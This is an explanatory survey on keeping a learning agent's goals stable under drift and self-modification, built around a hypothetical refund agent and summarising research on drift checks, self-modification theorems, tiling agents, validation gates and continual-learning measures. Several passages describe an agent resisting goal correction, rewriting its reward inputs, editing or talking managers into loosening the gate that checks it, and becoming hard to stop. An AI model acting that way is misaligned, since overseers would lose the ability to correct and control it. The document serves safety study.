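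| Week | Wrongful approvals | Rate | Change from last week | Change from launch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.0% | – | – | Launch |
| 1 | 52 | 1.3% | +0.3 | +0.3 | Release |
| 2 | 64 | 1.6% | +0.3 | +0.6 | Release |
| 3 | 80 | 2.0% | +0.4 | +1.0 | Release |
| 4 | 92 | 2.3% | +0.3 | +1.3 | Release |
| 5 | 108 | 2.7% | +0.4 | +1.7 | Hold back |

Every version comfortably passes the weekly check, so with that check alone the rate would reach 5% in about week 12 without raising an alarm. The comparison with the launch version stops the increase in week 5.

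If the shop receives 1,000 ineligible claims a week, the versions it released in weeks 1 to 4 have by then approved about 32 more of them than the launch version would have. A limit of 0.5 points above launch would have caught the shift in week 2, after about three extra approvals, but it would also hold back about 1% of unchanged versions by chance.

The week 4 version already contains most of the shift, so the shop restores the launch version. It also restores the memory and tools from launch, since Shao and colleagues found that drift can persist in those too. The shop looks for the cause before training again, because the same data would produce the same shift. It suspects the ratings, so it retrains the launch version on the same five weeks of claims without the ratings. The new version wrongly approves 44 of the 4,000 claims, or 1.1%, and goes into service. Until then, the shop has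 to do without everything the agent learned about new kinds of fraud.

### When the old behaviour is the mistake

In week 8 the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 60, which makes 300 of the 4,000 ineligible test claims valid. A version that follows the new rule approves all 300 and wrongly approves about 41 of the other 3,700. Under the old labels its error rate is 8.5%, so the procedure holds it back, even though most of the approvals counted as errors are correct under the new rule. Someone outside the training team has to relabel the 300 claims. The shop can still compare the agent with its launch version on the other 3,700, where its error rate is 1.1%.

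Replay causes a similar problem. In the shop's file of past decisions, clerks refused every return after 30 days. If an engineer corrects the agent to approve all the newly valid claims, weekly training on the old file will undo about half of that correction in seven weeks, just as it would undo half of any drift.

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, study when keeping old data helps. They compare a learner that trains on everything it has seen with one that starts afresh on each new task, and judge both by their average error while they learn. Old data usually speed up the start of a new task. But if old and new tasks conflict, the first learner settles on a compromise and keeps making extra errors for as long as the task lasts. The break-even duration is

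(total start-up error when starting afresh − total start-up error with old data) / (extra lasting error per step with old data).

Suppose the shop changes its rules from time to time. After each change, an agent that starts afresh makes 60 wrong decisions while it learns. An agent that keeps its old data makes only 10, plus 5 more every week because of outdated examples. The two methods cause the same number of errors if the rules last (60 − 10)/5 = 10 weeks. If the rules change every 4 weeks, keeping the old data causes 30 errors per set of rules instead of 60. If they change every 26 weeks, it causes 140. Beyond 10 weeks, the longer the rules last, the more errors the agent avoids by discarding the old data.

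Their experiments followed this pattern. On photographs of ten kinds of object, which change gradually from 2004 to 2014, keeping old data raised average accuracy from 47% to 68%. On five unrelated sets of images it lowered accuracy from 47% to 43%, and on ten robot tasks it lowered the success rate from 51% to 27%. But the learner that started afresh also discarded its weights, so the gain on the photographs may come partly from carrying weights over rather than replaying data. Lanzillota and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

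An intermediate method replays only the most recent tasks. In a simulation where the right answer wandered at random, the best number of tasks to keep was 173 when each task lasted one step, 17 when each lasted 10 steps, and 1 when each lasted 1,000. The best number depended on both the environment and the learning rate, so no fixed number suits every agent.

Lanzillota and colleagues stress that they have shown only that full retention is not always best. They say it remains the right standard where memory matters for reasons other than current performance. The refund agent, for example, may go years without a request for another customer's bank details, and replaying examples of refusing one would not reduce its average error in the meantime. The shop should keep replaying those examples anyway, and delete the ones that teach the 30-day rule.

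## What can be guaranteed when an agent can modify itself?

So far, the shop has decided when to change its refund agent and which version to deploy. An agent that can edit its own code, memory or tools makes some of these decisions itself, so whether its goal survives depends partly on what that goal leads it to choose.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect their goals unless their designers prevent it. Suppose the refund agent's goal is to pay valid claims and refuse the rest, and it could rewrite itself to pursue high ratings instead. It can predict that its rewritten self would pay invalid claims. That outcome is bad by its current goal, so it doesn't change the goal.

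Exceptions arise when an agent's goals affect how others treat it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it.

Omohundro's argument holds only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem and showed what can go wrong when an agent doesn't do both.

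### Three ways to value a modification

In this model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. Real agents can do less, but a guarantee that holds for this agent also holds for one with fewer options. Learning by a fixed rule doesn't count as self-modification here, because the rule is already part of the policy.

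Their main example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and that the agent gets an average utility of 0.6 per step by playing well. After the change, it would no longer care about winning and would get only 0.1 per step by its original utility function. Whether it makes the change depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

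| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent values each future moment using the utility function it will have at that moment. Switching to a function that always returns 1 therefore gets the highest possible value. In the worst case, the agent's only goal after the switch would be to survive and keep receiving that score, which could make it hard to stop.

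The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself. Modifying itself therefore looks as good to it as not doing so, and it may damage itself by accident. Designers can easily build such an agent if they treat it as separate from the world it acts on. The SEABench assistant made a similar mistake when it wrote itself a permanent rule about insurance forms.

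The realistic agent predicts that its changed self would play badly and counts this as a loss. It earns 0.6 for the present step and 0.1 for each step after that, which is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the original utility function, every later policy it adopts is optimal too. An optimal policy doesn't install a successor that would act worse after an observation that could occur, because doing so would lower the expected value of the present action. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each one after it. The agent may still install a successor that would act badly in situations it will never reach.

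Tětek and colleagues object that the result holds only with probability 1, not in every case. But the difference matters only for an agent that considers some observations impossible, since it would have no reason to care what its successor did after those observations. Everitt and colleagues rule out such agents.

The same stability becomes a problem if the original utility function is wrong. Suppose the refund agent's utility is its average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and it expects 0.8 per step. The shop wants to change the agent's goal to deciding claims correctly, after which its ratings would average 0.6. With γ = 0.9, keeping the old goal is worth 8 to the agent, and accepting the new one is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2. A realistic agent would therefore resist the correction if it could.

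A realistic agent may also resist learning. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what people want, it would prefer to keep the current one. It may even stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers expected utility.

The theorem doesn't rule out an agent corrupting its inputs. The realistic chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it may still rewrite the program that reports who won. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that the agent doesn't choose. When the shop's weekly training on ratings alters the refund agent's weights, the agent's reasons for keeping its goal have no effect on the change.

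### When the agent is only nearly optimal

No real agent always finds the best action, so Tětek and colleagues study an agent that starts within ε of optimal, meaning its first choice, including its choice of successor, is worth at most ε less than the best available choice.

Let δ be the value that the agent can expect to lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. At the start, discounting reduces this loss to γ^(t−1)δ. The agent's total loss at the start is at most ε, so γ^(t−1)δ is also at most ε, and

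δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

If utility is between 0 and 1 per step, the loss also cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), the maximum total discounted utility. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that maximum is 100. The bound starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold about every 229 steps, so it reaches the maximum after about 917 steps. Making the agent ten times as accurate at the start would delay this by only 229 steps. With heavier discounting, the bound reaches its maximum sooner. For γ = 0.9 and the same ε, it reaches its maximum of 10 after 66 steps.

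In the worst case, an agent works perfectly for 917 steps, replacing itself at each step with a successor that does the same, and the last successor then never does anything useful again. This failure is so distant that it lowers the value calculated at the start by only about 0.01.

A fixed policy could also work for 917 steps and then stop, so this failure doesn't require self-modification. Self-modification matters because it limits how long a guarantee of accuracy lasts. An agent that keeps one planner accurate to within ε in every situation never loses more than ε from any step onwards. But if the agent can replace its planner, the accuracy of its first choice guarantees less and less about later choices.

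The bound is also an average over everything the agent might observe. Suppose one observation has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the agent installs a successor that fails completely after it. The failure would lose 99 out of a possible 100, but the expected loss at the start is still below 0.01. (The printed version of this example attaches the failure to the common observation, which would make the expected loss far too large.)

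Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care only about the discounted total from the start, they lose at most 0.01. But designers often use a discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and people who depend on the agent at step 918 will care about what it does then.

Errors in what an agent wants or believes don't grow in this way. Suppose an agent's utility function is slightly wrong, but the agent always chooses the best action according to that function. Everitt and colleagues' theorem then implies that each successor is also optimal according to that function. The bound of 2d/(1 − γ) on the loss from a reward error of d is therefore the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The same reasoning applies to an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world.

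But an error that doesn't grow can still be large. If the agent's predictions of the next observation are wrong by at most b in total variation, Tětek and colleagues bound its loss at

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − b)).

With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the bound is 99.5 out of a possible 100, because an error of 1% per step adds up over a horizon of about 100 steps. Bringing the bound below 2 requires an error of about 0.01% per step.

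An agent that discounts too heavily can do almost as badly. With γ = 0.99, the next 69 steps are worth about as much as all later steps together. The agent would therefore choose 69 perfect steps followed by worthless ones over 69 worthless steps followed by perfect ones. If its designers' discount factor is 0.999, this choice loses about 867 of a possible 1,000. This loss, too, is no larger for an agent that can modify itself.

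The exponential bound describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every nearly optimal agent will deteriorate this much, and an agent whose errors are random might do better. They also make the pessimistic assumption that the agent can modify itself without limit, though they suspect that an agent with limited powers could change itself almost as much over a longer time.

The most important assumption is that nobody outside corrects the agent. If engineers could check every 100 steps that the agent was still within 0.01 of optimal, and replace it if it wasn't, the bound would never exceed about 0.027. But to do this, they would have to estimate the agent's entire future reward, including whatever its successors will earn, to within 0.01.

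### Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

A cautious designer might require a proof before every modification. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed design for a self-improving program, may rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. But a more capable successor will do things its creator can't work out in advance, so the creator has to approve the successor's way of making decisions without checking every decision.

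Researchers call agents "tiling" if they can create successors that share their important properties and create further successors like themselves, as identical tiles cover a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that if all these agents reason from the same axioms, trusting a successor means being able to prove that its conclusions will be true.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It knows that the successor will have a proof in T for every action it takes. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, it has to prove the following for every statement P of the form "this action is safe":

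if T proves P, then P is true.

Löb's theorem makes this impossible for any sensible T. Whenever T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. If an agent using T could prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose such a system, T, proves "if T proves P, then P is true". If we add "P is false" to T as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P. It can also prove that if T doesn't prove P, adding "P is false" creates no contradiction. The enlarged system can therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which is possible only if T proves P.

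One way around the obstacle is for each agent to build a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀. Repeating this step ten times gives T₁₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can begin a chain of ten successors, but the last one, which uses T₀, can't approve another in the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who described the obstacle in 2013, looked for designs that avoid this loss of strength.

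Another way is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99% sure that its successor's conclusions are true without proving it. Armstrong didn't show that these agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations.

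Probabilistic trust can still weaken over many generations. If each agent has a 1% chance of wrongly approving its successor, and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 successive approvals are all correct is about 37%.

Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't yet proved or refuted. According to the review by Everitt and colleagues, it avoids the Gödelian obstacles for agents that reason about improved versions of themselves. However, it is a theory of belief and doesn't specify what goals those versions should have. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

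Designers can also prevent the agent from changing the part of itself that approves changes, and let it modify only the rest. The agent then never has to approve a replacement for that part, but it can't improve the part either, so any mistake there is permanent unless people correct it.

Any proof that a successor keeps its creator's goal also requires a formal statement of that goal, and a trained network doesn't come with one.

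### Limiting what the agent can become

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask whether an agent that keeps modifying itself can still learn reliably from data. The danger is that the agent becomes flexible enough to fit anything, including noise.

Suppose the refund agent gives each claim a score x between −1 and 1 and approves it if some polynomial in x is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 allows only a single cutoff, while one of degree 19 can match any decisions on 20 claims with different scores, even random ones. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit to past claims, it may memorise those claims and learn nothing about new ones.

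The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of cases for which a set of prediction rules can produce every possible combination of answers. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1, or 20 for degree 19.

Wang and colleagues consider the family of all rules the agent could ever use, given how it chooses modifications. They prove that reliable learning from this family is possible if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Reliable" here means that some number of examples is enough for the learner to get close to the best rule in the family, with high probability, whatever the source of the data.

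Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough. If each version uses one fixed rule, its VC dimension is 0, but an agent that can rewrite itself to use any rule can still fit any data. Separate limits on an agent's model and tools aren't enough either, because together they may allow rules that neither would allow alone.

The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do well without them. Their proof that some agents will outgrow their data also requires the special assumption that the agent's utility function includes a bonus for flexibility.

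To keep an agent within the limit, they propose a Two-Gate rule. The agent may adopt a modification only if it passes both of these tests:

- **Validation.** The error rate on a separate validation set falls by at least 2v + τ. Here τ is a margin chosen in advance, and v is the most by which the measured error of any permitted rule is likely to differ from its true error.
- **Capacity.** The new version's rules all belong to a family fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most a limit K.

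The measured error rates of the old and new rules may each be wrong by up to v, so a measured improvement of 2v + τ means that the true error rate has fallen by at least τ. This limits the number of modifications. For example, an agent that starts with an error rate of 0.30 can make at most (0.30 − 0.10)/0.02 = 10 modifications if the best permitted rule has an error rate of 0.10 and τ is 0.02.

In practice it would probably make fewer modifications. The value of v is roughly √((K + ln(1/p))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and p is the probability that the measurements are further off than v. If K = 100, p = 0.05 and the unspecified constant in front of the formula is 1, reducing v to 0.01 takes about a million examples. The measured error then has to fall by 0.04 for each modification, which leaves room for only five if the measurements happen to be exact. With 8,000 examples,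 the size of the shop's probe set, v would be about 0.11. The measured error would then have to fall by about 0.25, but the true error could fall by at most 0.20.

The rule limits prediction errors but not changes of goal. Suppose the shop labels each validation claim with the decision that got the higher customer rating. The refund agent's error rate then falls as it learns to make the decisions customers like, so it could pass both gates ten times while its rate of wrongful approvals climbed from 1% to 50%. Labels from careful clerks would prevent this, but only for the kinds of claim in the validation set.

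The guarantee also assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source. If fraudsters adapt to the agent, its true error can rise even if the agent doesn't modify itself. The limit of ten would then no longer hold, because the agent could keep improving as the problem got harder.

### Protecting the gate

The guarantee disappears if the agent can edit the gate. If it changes the margin from 0.02 to −0.02, each modification may raise the true error by up to 0.02, and the number of modifications has no limit. An agent may have a reason to loosen the margin if the gate keeps rejecting changes that would raise its utility.

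Wang and colleagues therefore require either that the gate never changes or that every change to it preserves the limit on capacity. Allowing changes leads to a regress, because something has to check changes to the gate, and something else has to check changes to that. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, suggest several ways to protect the gate, including outside approval, hardware restrictions and monitors that the agent can't alter. The shop could let the refund agent propose modifications but run the tests on a separate server that the agent can't access. This might not be enough, because an agent can also modify itself indirectly, by exploiting bugs or influencing its operators, as Tětek and colleagues point out. For example, the refund agent could persuade the shop's managers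 to lower the margin without breaking into the server.

The 2026 paper also argues that the gate should test whether people can still correct the agent. An agent that edits its own learning rule might behave well in every test but respond less and less to human feedback. The paper proposes rejecting any modification that leaves the agent too unresponsive to a fixed set of corrections.

Its evidence for this danger comes from a small artificial classification task. One learner stopped training when the sum of its step sizes reached 2.40, and another continued until the sum reached 5.76. Their accuracy on ordinary test data was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058. The researchers then gave both learners the same limited correction, which raised accuracy on similar cases by 0.50 percentage points for the first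 and 0.44 for the second.

That difference of 0.06 points is small compared with the reported variation of 0.3 to 0.4 points in each figure, so it could be due to chance. Also, neither learner chose its own modifications. The second just trained for longer, and the researchers present the experiment only as an illustration.

The shop could test its refund agent more directly before accepting a modification. It could train a copy of the modified agent and a copy of the launch version on the same 200 decisions that clerks had corrected. If wrongful approvals on other claims fell much less in the modified copy, the shop would have reason to reject the modification, even if the modified agent's current decisions were better.

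## How can stability be defined without a fixed set of states?

Most of the results so far compare an agent before and after a change across the same set of states. This makes stability easy to define, because a policy is stable once it gives the same action probabilities as before in every state. Even a contraction requires a distance between policies, and computing that distance requires a set of states in which to compare them.

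To apply the definition, the shop would have to see its refund agent in the same state twice. An environment state is a full description of the agent's surroundings, including what each customer did with the item and what the fraudsters are planning. The agent sees only a history of claims and its own actions, which grows with every claim, so no history occurs twice. If the agent has two actions and a claim can look ten different ways, there are 20 possible histories after one claim and about 10 trillion after ten. The agent acts only once on each history, so nobody can check whether it would still act the same way.

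In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent can return to any square of a grid or replay any position in Go, but that it can also eventually stop learning in these tasks. They connect the need for continual learning to the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far richer than anything an agent can represent. Such a world appears to change even if its laws are fixed. For example, if fraud rises every December, an agent that remembers only the past month will see each rise as new.

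### Counting the states an agent needs

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, define stability by looking at the agent's state instead of the environment's. An agent state includes everything inside the agent that affects what it does next, such as its weights, memory and update rules. A bounded agent has a finite set of these states, a starting state s₀, a policy π that gives the probability of each action in each agent state, and an update rule u:

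sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

The agent's new state depends only on its previous state, its last action and the latest observation. Retraining therefore moves the agent from one state to another, and π never changes, so checking whether π has changed would be no use.

Their first measure, the minimal size from time t, is the smallest number of states n such that, whatever has happened up to time t or any later time, some agent with n states would behave exactly as this one does from then on. Suppose all claims look the same, and an agent refuses the first ten and approves every later one. It has to count claims to know when to switch, so it needs 11 states at the start. After three claims it needs 8, and after ten it needs only 1. Minimal size never rises and cannot fall below 1, so it must eventually stop falling. Abel and colleagues call the value where it stops the limiting size, and they count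 the agent's behaviour as converged once the minimal size reaches that value.

The second measure, distortion, concerns performance, which is some summary of the agent's expected future reward. Distortion from time t is the largest difference in performance between any two later moments when the agent is in the same agent state. Suppose an agent has only one state and always refuses, and the shop gives it a reward of 0 for each of the first ten decisions and 1 for each decision after that. If performance means the next reward, distortion is 1 until the reward changes and 0 afterwards. Distortion can't rise over time either, and its limit is called the limiting distortion.

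In a bandit problem, an agent that settles on fixed probabilities for its actions has a limiting size of 1 and a limiting distortion of 0. In a Markov decision process, where the latest observation reveals the environment state, an agent that settles on a fixed response to each observation needs at most one state per observation.

Abel and colleagues state that its limiting distortion is also 0, but this needs a further condition. For example, an agent with a single state could walk back and forth between two rooms forever, earning 1 on leaving one room and −1 on leaving the other. Its response to each observation is fixed, yet the same agent state comes before both rewards, so the distortion in the next reward stays at 2. In their proof, they compare the agent's actions at the two moments but overlook that the environment may be in different states. The result holds if the agent's state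 always records the latest observation, which they prove separately. They also show that a learning agent that lumps two environment states together can have a positive limiting distortion.

The two measures can settle at different times. For the agent that always refuses, size settles at once and distortion settles only when the payments begin. If the reward never changes, the agent that switches after ten claims has zero distortion throughout, but its size settles only at the tenth claim. (Abel and colleagues use a similar agent, which alternates between two actions for ten steps and then stops, and give its initial size as 2. Unless an observation tells it when to stop, it too has to count, so the true figure is 10 or 11. Their conclusion is unaffected.)

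Bounded agents also raise a problem for classical convergence proofs. The usual proof for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, requires step sizes that keep shrinking, but an agent with finitely many states can store only finitely many step sizes. Abel and colleagues leave open whether a bounded version of Q-learning can converge in the classical sense.

### What size and distortion miss

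Both sequences have limits for every bounded agent in every environment, so the shop learns nothing from knowing that an agent will converge. Agents can differ only in what the limits are and how long the sequences take to reach them.

Even those can fail to reveal a change of goal. For example, three agents face identical ineligible claims and earn 1 for each refusal.

| Behaviour | Size at the start | Limiting size | Size settles after | Distortion |
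|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses for ever | 1 | 1 | 0 claims | 0 |
| Refuses 10 claims, then approves for ever | 11 | 1 | 10 claims | 0 |
| Refuses 52 claims, approves 52, and repeats | 104 | 104 | 0 claims | 0 |

The first two agents have the same limiting size, although they end up doing opposite things. The second agent's size falls by one with every claim during the countdown, because size measures how complicated the remaining behaviour is. It does not jump when the agent changes sides. By this definition, the third agent has converged from the first claim, although it reverses its behaviour every 52 claims for as long as it runs.

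Distortion misses all of this because it compares only moments when the agent's state is the same. When the second agent begins to approve claims, it enters a state it has never been in. A language model also enters a new state when its weights change, because the weights are part of its state. A new objective stored in the weights therefore counts as a legitimate reason for performance to differ. Distortion can, however, detect a change in the environment that the agent has failed to record.

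An agent's final behaviour can be unpredictable even if its limiting size is 1, because the definition allows a different replacement agent for each history. If the refund agent approves everything forever when its first rating is five stars, and refuses everything forever otherwise, its size is 1 after that rating in both cases.

Both measures are also impractical for real systems. A bounded agent must eventually repeat a state because it has finitely many, but with just 100 bits of memory and one update per second, the first repeat could take about 4 × 10²² years. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, not counting its notes. If those notes are dated, no state will recur until someone deletes them. The shop could treat nearly identical agent states as the same, but it would then have to decide which differences matter, and a small change in the weights can be the kind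 of difference it is looking for. Abel and colleagues leave methods for estimating either quantity to future work.

### Learning that never stops

Abel and colleagues use their picture of an agent switching among base policies to define continual reinforcement learning. An agent is a continual learner relative to a chosen set of base policies if it never settles permanently on one of them. A learning problem is continual if all of its best agents are continual learners.

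Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the chosen set of base policies. The agent that reverses every 52 claims is a continual learner if the base policies are "always refuse" and "always approve", because it never stops switching between them. If the whole cycle of 104 claims counts as one base policy, the agent has followed it from the start and never learns. The shop faces the same choice when it decides whether a seasonal change in its agent is drift or part of a stable routine.

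Recurring states don't guarantee that the best agent will stop learning, though. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) shows that an agent can be a continual learner even under assumptions resembling ergodicity, which roughly means that long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where the agent started.

### Comparing agents from where they stand

Elelimy and her co-authors reject four foundations of reinforcement learning research: modelling the world as a Markov decision process, treating a finished policy as the goal of learning, judging agents by their expected total reward, and testing them on tasks that restart. They replace the Markov decision process with a "history process", which assumes only finite sets of actions and observations and a probability for each observation given everything that has happened so far. Instead of a finished policy, they focus on the agent's behaviour as it learns,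 because at any moment all of its past counts as training and all of its future as a test. They also call for test environments that never reset.

Their replacement for expected total reward is deviation regret. A deviation is a rule for altering the agent's policy, such as "use the launch version instead". At each step t, one takes the history that the agent has actually reached and compares two expected rewards over the next H steps:

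deviation regret = average over t of (reward with the deviation − reward without it).

Discounting restarts at each t, so rewards further ahead count for less, but late situations matter as much as early ones. No state has to recur, because both sides of each comparison start from the same history. In an earlier version of *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy used the name "hindsight rationality" for agents whose deviation regret tends to zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

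The later paper gives an example with two rooms. Each step spent in the first room gives a reward of 1, each step in the second gives 2, and switching rooms gives −10. With a discount factor of ½, staying in the second room forever has a value of 4. An agent that has already moved to the first room can get 2 by staying there, or −10 + ½ × 4 = −8 by going back. Deviation regret compares only the options the agent has now, so staying in the first room incurs none, whereas ordinary regret compares the agent with one that never left the second room. If the discount factor were above 11/12, going back would have the higher value, and staying would incur deviation regret.

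For the refund agent, the natural deviation is to return to the launch version, with rewards calculated from the original objective. With H = 1 and a loss of 1 per wrongful approval, deviation regret equals ordinary regret against that version, which is 0.04 per ineligible claim.

The shop could estimate this from its records without running the launch version on live claims. It would weight each recorded decision by its probability under the launch version divided by its probability under the current one. An approval gets a weight of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the current version's average loss of 0.05 becomes 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is the launch version's loss. Over several steps, the weights multiply. The researchers prove that the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate, provided that the agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability c at every step. (The algorithm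 as printed subtracts the two rewards in the wrong order, but the proof has them the right way round.)

The weights can be as large as 1/cᴴ, which for c = 0.05 and H = 10 is about 10 trillion. In practice, the launch version is close enough to the current one that no weight exceeds 1.6 over ten claims. The condition itself is a more serious difficulty, because if the current version approved every claim of some kind, the records would contain no refusals to learn from. The shop would then have to make the agent refuse some of those claims at random.

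The researchers trained ten copies of an agent on a never-resetting version of Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. By about 20 million steps, none of the copies was still learning successfully. The researchers used earlier versions of each agent's own network as deviations. Once an agent had failed, the best of these would almost always have earned more reward from the same point. A falling reward would also have shown that something was wrong, but not that a better policy was available to the agent.

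Deviation regret can't rank agents, because each agent faces situations that its own earlier actions helped create. The researchers imagine a first choice that leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong player. Comparing how well two agents adapted would make little sense if they had ended up in different games.

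For the same reason, deviation regret can understate the harm from drift. It takes the present situation as given, including the part that drift caused. Suppose the refund agent's leniency attracts a fraud ring, and ineligible claims rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a week. The agent now wrongly approves 150 a week. The launch version would have approved 30 of these 3,000 claims, so deviation regret is 120. But if the launch version had stayed in service and the fraud ring had never come, it would have approved only 10, so drift caused 140 extra wrong approvals a week.

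### Where does the agent end and the world begin?

The shop also has to decide which parts of its system count as the agent. Suppose the refund agent sends doubtful claims to a second agent that inspects photographs. The inspector used to examine 90% of these claims, but after retraining it examines only 60%. If only the refund agent counts as the agent, its environment has changed, because sending a forged photograph for inspection is now less likely to expose it. If both together count as the agent, the agent has changed and the environment hasn't. A log that covers only the refund agent would show an unchanged policy with worse results.

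In *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, Malenfant studies this moving boundary. A group of agents plays a game with fixed rules, and the partners learn between rounds. He averages over what the partners do in each state to obtain the environment that one agent faces in a given round. He proves that the absolute changes in the probabilities of what happens next add up to at most twice the total variation distance between the partners' old and new policies. In the example, the inspector's policy moves by 0.3. If every inspection catches the forgery, the chance of detection falls by 0.3 and the chance of a miss rises by 0.3. These changes add up to 0.6, the maximum the bound allows.

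Malenfant also defines stability without comparing policies state by state. He looks for a pattern that most successful runs share, such as "inspect, then pay", and calculates its coverage, the share of successful runs that contain it. If a run succeeds with probability p, and the probabilities of whole runs change by at most ε in total variation, coverage falls by at most ε/p, as long as ε is too small to eliminate all successful runs with the pattern. The bound is weaker when success is rarer. With p = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, a pattern found in 95% of successful runs is still in at least 85% of them.

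This definition has to allow some exceptions, because a pattern found in every successful run loses that status as soon as the partner has even a tiny chance of opening another route, even if little else has changed. The agent never has to return to a particular state within a run, but the runs have to be repeatable, because the theorem compares runs with the same start, the same definition of success and the same fixed test policy.

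### When the agent replaces its concepts

So far the objective has stayed fixed while the agent's situation or behaviour changed. But an objective has to refer to something, and a learning agent may replace the concepts in which its designers wrote it. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. It then has a goal it can't evaluate, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. (An ontology here is an agent's model of what exists and how it behaves.)

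His proposal is to translate new states into old ones. Let φ give, for each state of the new model, a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The new value of a state is then the average of the old values:

U_new(s) = sum over old states x of φ(x | s) × U_old(x).

He chooses φ together with a second translation in the opposite direction, so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new model, he translates the current state into the old model, predicts the result there and translates it back. The error is the KL divergence between this prediction and the new model's own prediction. He measures error the same way in the opposite direction and for predictions of what the agent will see, then picks the pair of translations with the lowest total error.

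De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes its corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation he found matches the two ends with the old ends and splits the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third squares. The last two columns show the translated versions of the goal he gives the agent, standing at the right end, and of another goal that values the old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

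| New square | Old square | Value if only the right end counts | Value if the old squares count 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Both results look sensible, but they make the translation seem more accurate than it is. In the new model, an agent that moves right from the middle square always reaches square 4. Predicting the same move through the old model gives only a 36% probability of reaching square 4 and a 50% probability of reaching the right end. The goals still translate sensibly despite this error because the ends of the corridor are easy to recognise.

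De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. His search for a translation got stuck in several local optima, and the translation he reports was the best of ten attempts. The computation is also infeasible for large models. The method requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions, so it wouldn't cover the refund agent once a new tool lets that agent read photographs.

A deeper problem is that the translation depends only on how states behave. Suppose the old model distinguishes honest from dishonest customers, but both kinds produce the same evidence and respond the same way to every action. A translation that swaps them has the same error as one that doesn't. If the agent's goal is to pay honest customers, the translated goal could be to pay dishonest ones.

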